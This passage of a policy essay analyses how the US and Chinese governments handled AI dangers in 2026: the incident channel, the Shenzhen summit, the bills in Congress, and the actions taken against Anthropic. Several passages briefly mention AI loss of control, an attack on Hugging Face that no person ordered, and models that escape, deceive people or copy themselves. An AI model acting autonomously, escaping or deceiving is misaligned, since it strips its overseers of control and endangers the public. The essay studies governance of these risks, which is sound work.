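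Rivalry is hard to separate from secrecy because rivalry is the usual reason for keeping weapons information secret. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the hidden fact would have helped the enemy. Details of how to defeat a bomb's safety switch might have helped a saboteur. The Soviet Union would have learned very little from the iodine in a dead sheep's thyroid, so the AEC mainly protected itself by classifying the reports. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so leaded petrol may be as useful a comparison for AI as nuclear weapons.

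Filtering also implies trusting weak evidence about enemies too much. Many Americans did this in the late 1950s, when politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The gap was largely imaginary, and Eisenhower had doubted it all along, but the country hurried to build missiles to close it during the same years that the AEC was playing down a real danger.

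Filtering fits these cases best. Elevation explains why so much evidence existed, since military budgets paid for Sandia's tests and the AEC's bone samples, but not why officials were slow to use the results. Resistance fits the AEC's handling of the sheep case well, but not the test ban.

Besides looking for an enemy, officials acted more readily when the remedy left the weapons programme intact. The test ban moved explosions underground, and coded locks let the services spread their bombs more widely, but repairing old bombs took money from new ones. The contrast between the locks and the repairs is the clearest evidence that an enemy mattered, but it has another explanation: Kennedy took a personal interest in the locks, and fitting one was easier than rebuilding a warhead.

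## Where governments acted on AI danger despite the rivalry

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The hotline let the two governments talk in a crisis but didn't limit any weapons, while the treaty required them to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to something like the hotline for AI. Their agreement is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the resistance hypothesis, because a government that treats every warning as a threat has little reason to set up a line for receiving warnings. But like the 1963 hotline, the agreement didn't require either country to give up much.

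### From Beijing to Washington

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and hackers, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the plan more broadly. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" and spoke of promoting both the development and the governance of AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

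The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought the administration was right to put AI on the agenda. It pointed out that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. But it noted that the first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, had made no meaningful progress.

Lawder reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. Bessent wanted to build American practices and values into the result and then "roll those out to the world". Officials who make the race argument usually claim that safety measures endanger the American lead, but Bessent thought the lead made safety talks possible. If he is right, the talks would be most likely to fail when the two countries are level,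 which is also when each has the least room for caution.

American officials were still preparing for AI safety talks with China in early September. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), published five days before Amodei called for a slowdown, reports that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. Trump then called the idea of an AI catastrophe a hoax in posts on 14 September, but his officials went ahead, and Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these exchanges alongside the trade consultations.

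This is fairly good evidence that the president's denial did not control what his government did. It is weaker evidence that officials were responding to the danger, because AI was one item in a negotiation that also covered tariffs, rare earths and farm goods. Promising to talk about AI commits a government to little and makes a summit look productive.

On 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic in his talks with Xi, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

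### An incident channel without thresholds

After the three-day visit ended, the two governments published nearly identical statements of their terms, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They promised a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese statement kept the term "AI".

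Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or provides a penalty for failing to report one. Berkowitz points out that nobody outside the talks knew what kind of incident would be serious enough to justify using the channel. By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

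These gaps matter because a country has good reasons to keep quiet about its own accidents. Suppose that reporting an incident does a country 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, but prevents 5 units of harm to it, because the rival can help contain the damage, and 30 units of harm to the rival. A government that considers only that incident will stay quiet, since reporting leaves it 5 units worse off. If each country has one such incident and both report, each ends up 25 units better off than if neither had. The figures are invented, but they show why the channel depends on each government expecting the other to use it.

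Some people on the Chinese side seem to have seen the problem. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a social media account linked to Chinese state television, says that time was too short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. It proposes that they agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not. It gives a good reason for reporting, which is that nobody can learn how the danger develops without a record of cases.

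Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, who work on security and technology policy, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the US and China need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis occurs. A channel that officials use for small incidents would be more credible in a large one. The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts considered such working-level steps noteworthy even though the visit brought no major breakthrough.

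### What came of it in Shenzhen

On 10 November, ahead of the next meeting, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Pre-release testing and human control are both relevant to loss of control, so this agenda was wider than the one he had described in May.

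Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the agreement does not oblige either country to do anything.

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. The idea was partly old, since Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets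 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention an agreement on military decisions, but it quotes Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. In October the Chinese foreign ministry would not give a date and referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua described a dialogue session in Shenzhen. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the presidents met, still described the next round as due in November.

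Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department took a step in the rivalry that had real force: it tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. So he accepted evidence of danger from AI and used it as a reason to go faster. That reasoning holds for hacking, where a better model can help defenders, but it would not work for a model its own developer could not control.

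### Beijing's selective warnings

Chinese officials have talked about loss of control of AI despite the rivalry. Xi raised human control of AI with Trump in September and November, and the state-linked article proposes that each country tell the other immediately if a model escapes. A Chinese technical standard had already recommended in 2024 that companies be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. In Caixin, a leading Chinese news outlet, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

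Beijing judges warnings partly by who gives them. Xi urged safeguards at the White House less than two weeks after two Chinese ministries attacked the American calls for a slowdown. He was warning of the same danger as Amodei, but he asked for cooperation, while Amodei had proposed restricting China's supply of chips.

Such statements also benefit China by making it look responsible and supporting its wish for a larger part in writing the rules, one of the three aims 玉渊谭天 sets out for the dialogue. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches. Beijing has been willing to slow its own companies down, as when its security assessment held up Baidu's chatbot. But that assessment covers political content as well as safety, and the government may have cared mainly about the politics.

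China's record on misuse is less reassuring. The Chinese government could presumably have stopped Z.ai from giving away GLM-5.3, a strong hacking model with weak safeguards, but did not. American officials did almost the reverse, acting on hacking but saying little about loss of control. Each government may find it easiest to talk about dangers whose remedies would not hurt its own companies. Restricting open-weight releases would hurt Chinese companies because the releases help them win users abroad, whereas a general statement about human control does not hurt them.

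### Washington after the hoax posts

The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the elevation hypothesis, because it gives the subject a higher rank and people with access to secrets. It fits filtering equally well, because intelligence agencies mostly study foreign enemies. Whether the task force examines accidents in American models, and whether it can act on what it finds, would distinguish the two.

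Trump's tone softened further in early November. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He was again arguing that competition with China outweighed the danger, instead of denying the danger. His condition was looser than the one he had set in May, and every testing scheme the White House considered in 2026 would have met it. But Bloomberg reported that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", although he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes him as opposing global regulation that could constrain the technology.

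It is unclear what changed his tone. AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen since September, which would justify the change. He may also have had an electoral motive, because Republicans were about to lose both houses of Congress in an election in which AI was a newly prominent issue.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

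| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

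The SAFE AI Act is the most interesting case for the three hypotheses. Its liability rule would cover an attack that no person ordered, like the one on Hugging Face. Officials who worried only about enemies would not write such a rule. The Act's limit on capabilities directly contradicts the race argument because it would let the government deliberately slow down American companies.

None of the three bills was law by early December, so they show that their sponsors take the danger seriously, but not that the government does. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If Congress passed the bills and he refused to sign them because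 of China, that would be evidence that the rivalry was causing resistance to AI safety measures in the White House but not in Congress.

### Security powers used on Anthropic

In June 2026 the White House blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. For those weeks, officials put evidence of danger ahead of an American company's commercial lead, and they didn't need a new law to do it. This is evidence against simple resistance, under which a government that believed in the race would not hold back its own leading developer.

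The case supports filtering more than elevation, because the danger was again hacking. It is an imperfect test, though, because the White House had been stricter with Anthropic than with OpenAI that spring, and hostility to the company may have made officials more willing to act on a plausible concern about safeguards.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had much less to do with evidence of danger. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The designation marks a company as a security risk to the government that buys from it, so the Pentagon used a security power against a developer that had asked for limits.

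Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

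The government's argument has some basis, because an army that relies on a model has reason to worry if a private company could change how the model behaves during a war. But this worry is about who controls the model, and would apply even if the model were perfectly safe. The Shenzhen agreement makes the refusal of any restrictions look even odder. Less than two months after the appeals ruling, Bessent praised a promise that AI would not be autonomous in major military actions, which overlaps with one of the limits Anthropic had wanted. The government seems to have objected more to a supplier setting the limit than to the limit itself.

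A punishment like this could discourage other developers from raising concerns. There is little sign that it silenced Anthropic. Amodei called for a slowdown while the case was before the courts.

### Voters and the race

The studies that mention China give little support to the idea that voters would punish officials for falling behind it, though officials who cite China often assume they would. In the older experiment that GovAI describes, an appeal to stay ahead of China had little effect on people. In Engagious's tests, the conservative men who worried about China mostly wanted a binding agreement with it, which is a different remedy from the president's.

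Neither study shows what voters would choose if a safety measure clearly meant the United States would lose its lead. The first predates current models, and the second tested messages on particular groups. The midterm elections don't provide clear evidence either. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, although groups campaigning for safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. A politician could reasonably conclude that supporting safeguards is no longer a risk, but not that voters have rejected the race argument.

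### Hacking drew action and loss of control drew words

| Danger | Between Washington and Beijing | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Incident channel, talks on monitoring attacks | June order on testing, two models blocked |
| AI acting alone in war | Spoken agreement, reported by Bessent | Pentagon refused a supplier's limits |
| Loss of control of civilian models | General statements about human control | Proposals in Congress |
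| Biological weapons | Not named in the September terms on AI | Outside the threshold in the June order |

The filtering hypothesis does not easily explain why officials acted on hacking but not on biological weapons. Both clearly involve an enemy, so officials who looked only for enemies should have acted on both. The quality of the evidence explains the difference better. Criminals were already using AI to hack, and Mythos had found flaws in real software, while nobody had yet shown that a model had helped someone carry out a biological attack. The warning about hacking also had a powerful audience that the others lacked, because bankers had money at stake. By May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their systems, according to Lawder.

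The same explanation works less well for loss of control after July, because the attack on Hugging Face was public and outside evaluators investigated it. By December, the United States had responded with a channel for reporting future attacks, a task force and three bills that had not passed. Governments can need more than a few months to act on any new danger, with or without a rival, but the White House had issued an order on hacking only about two months after Mythos.
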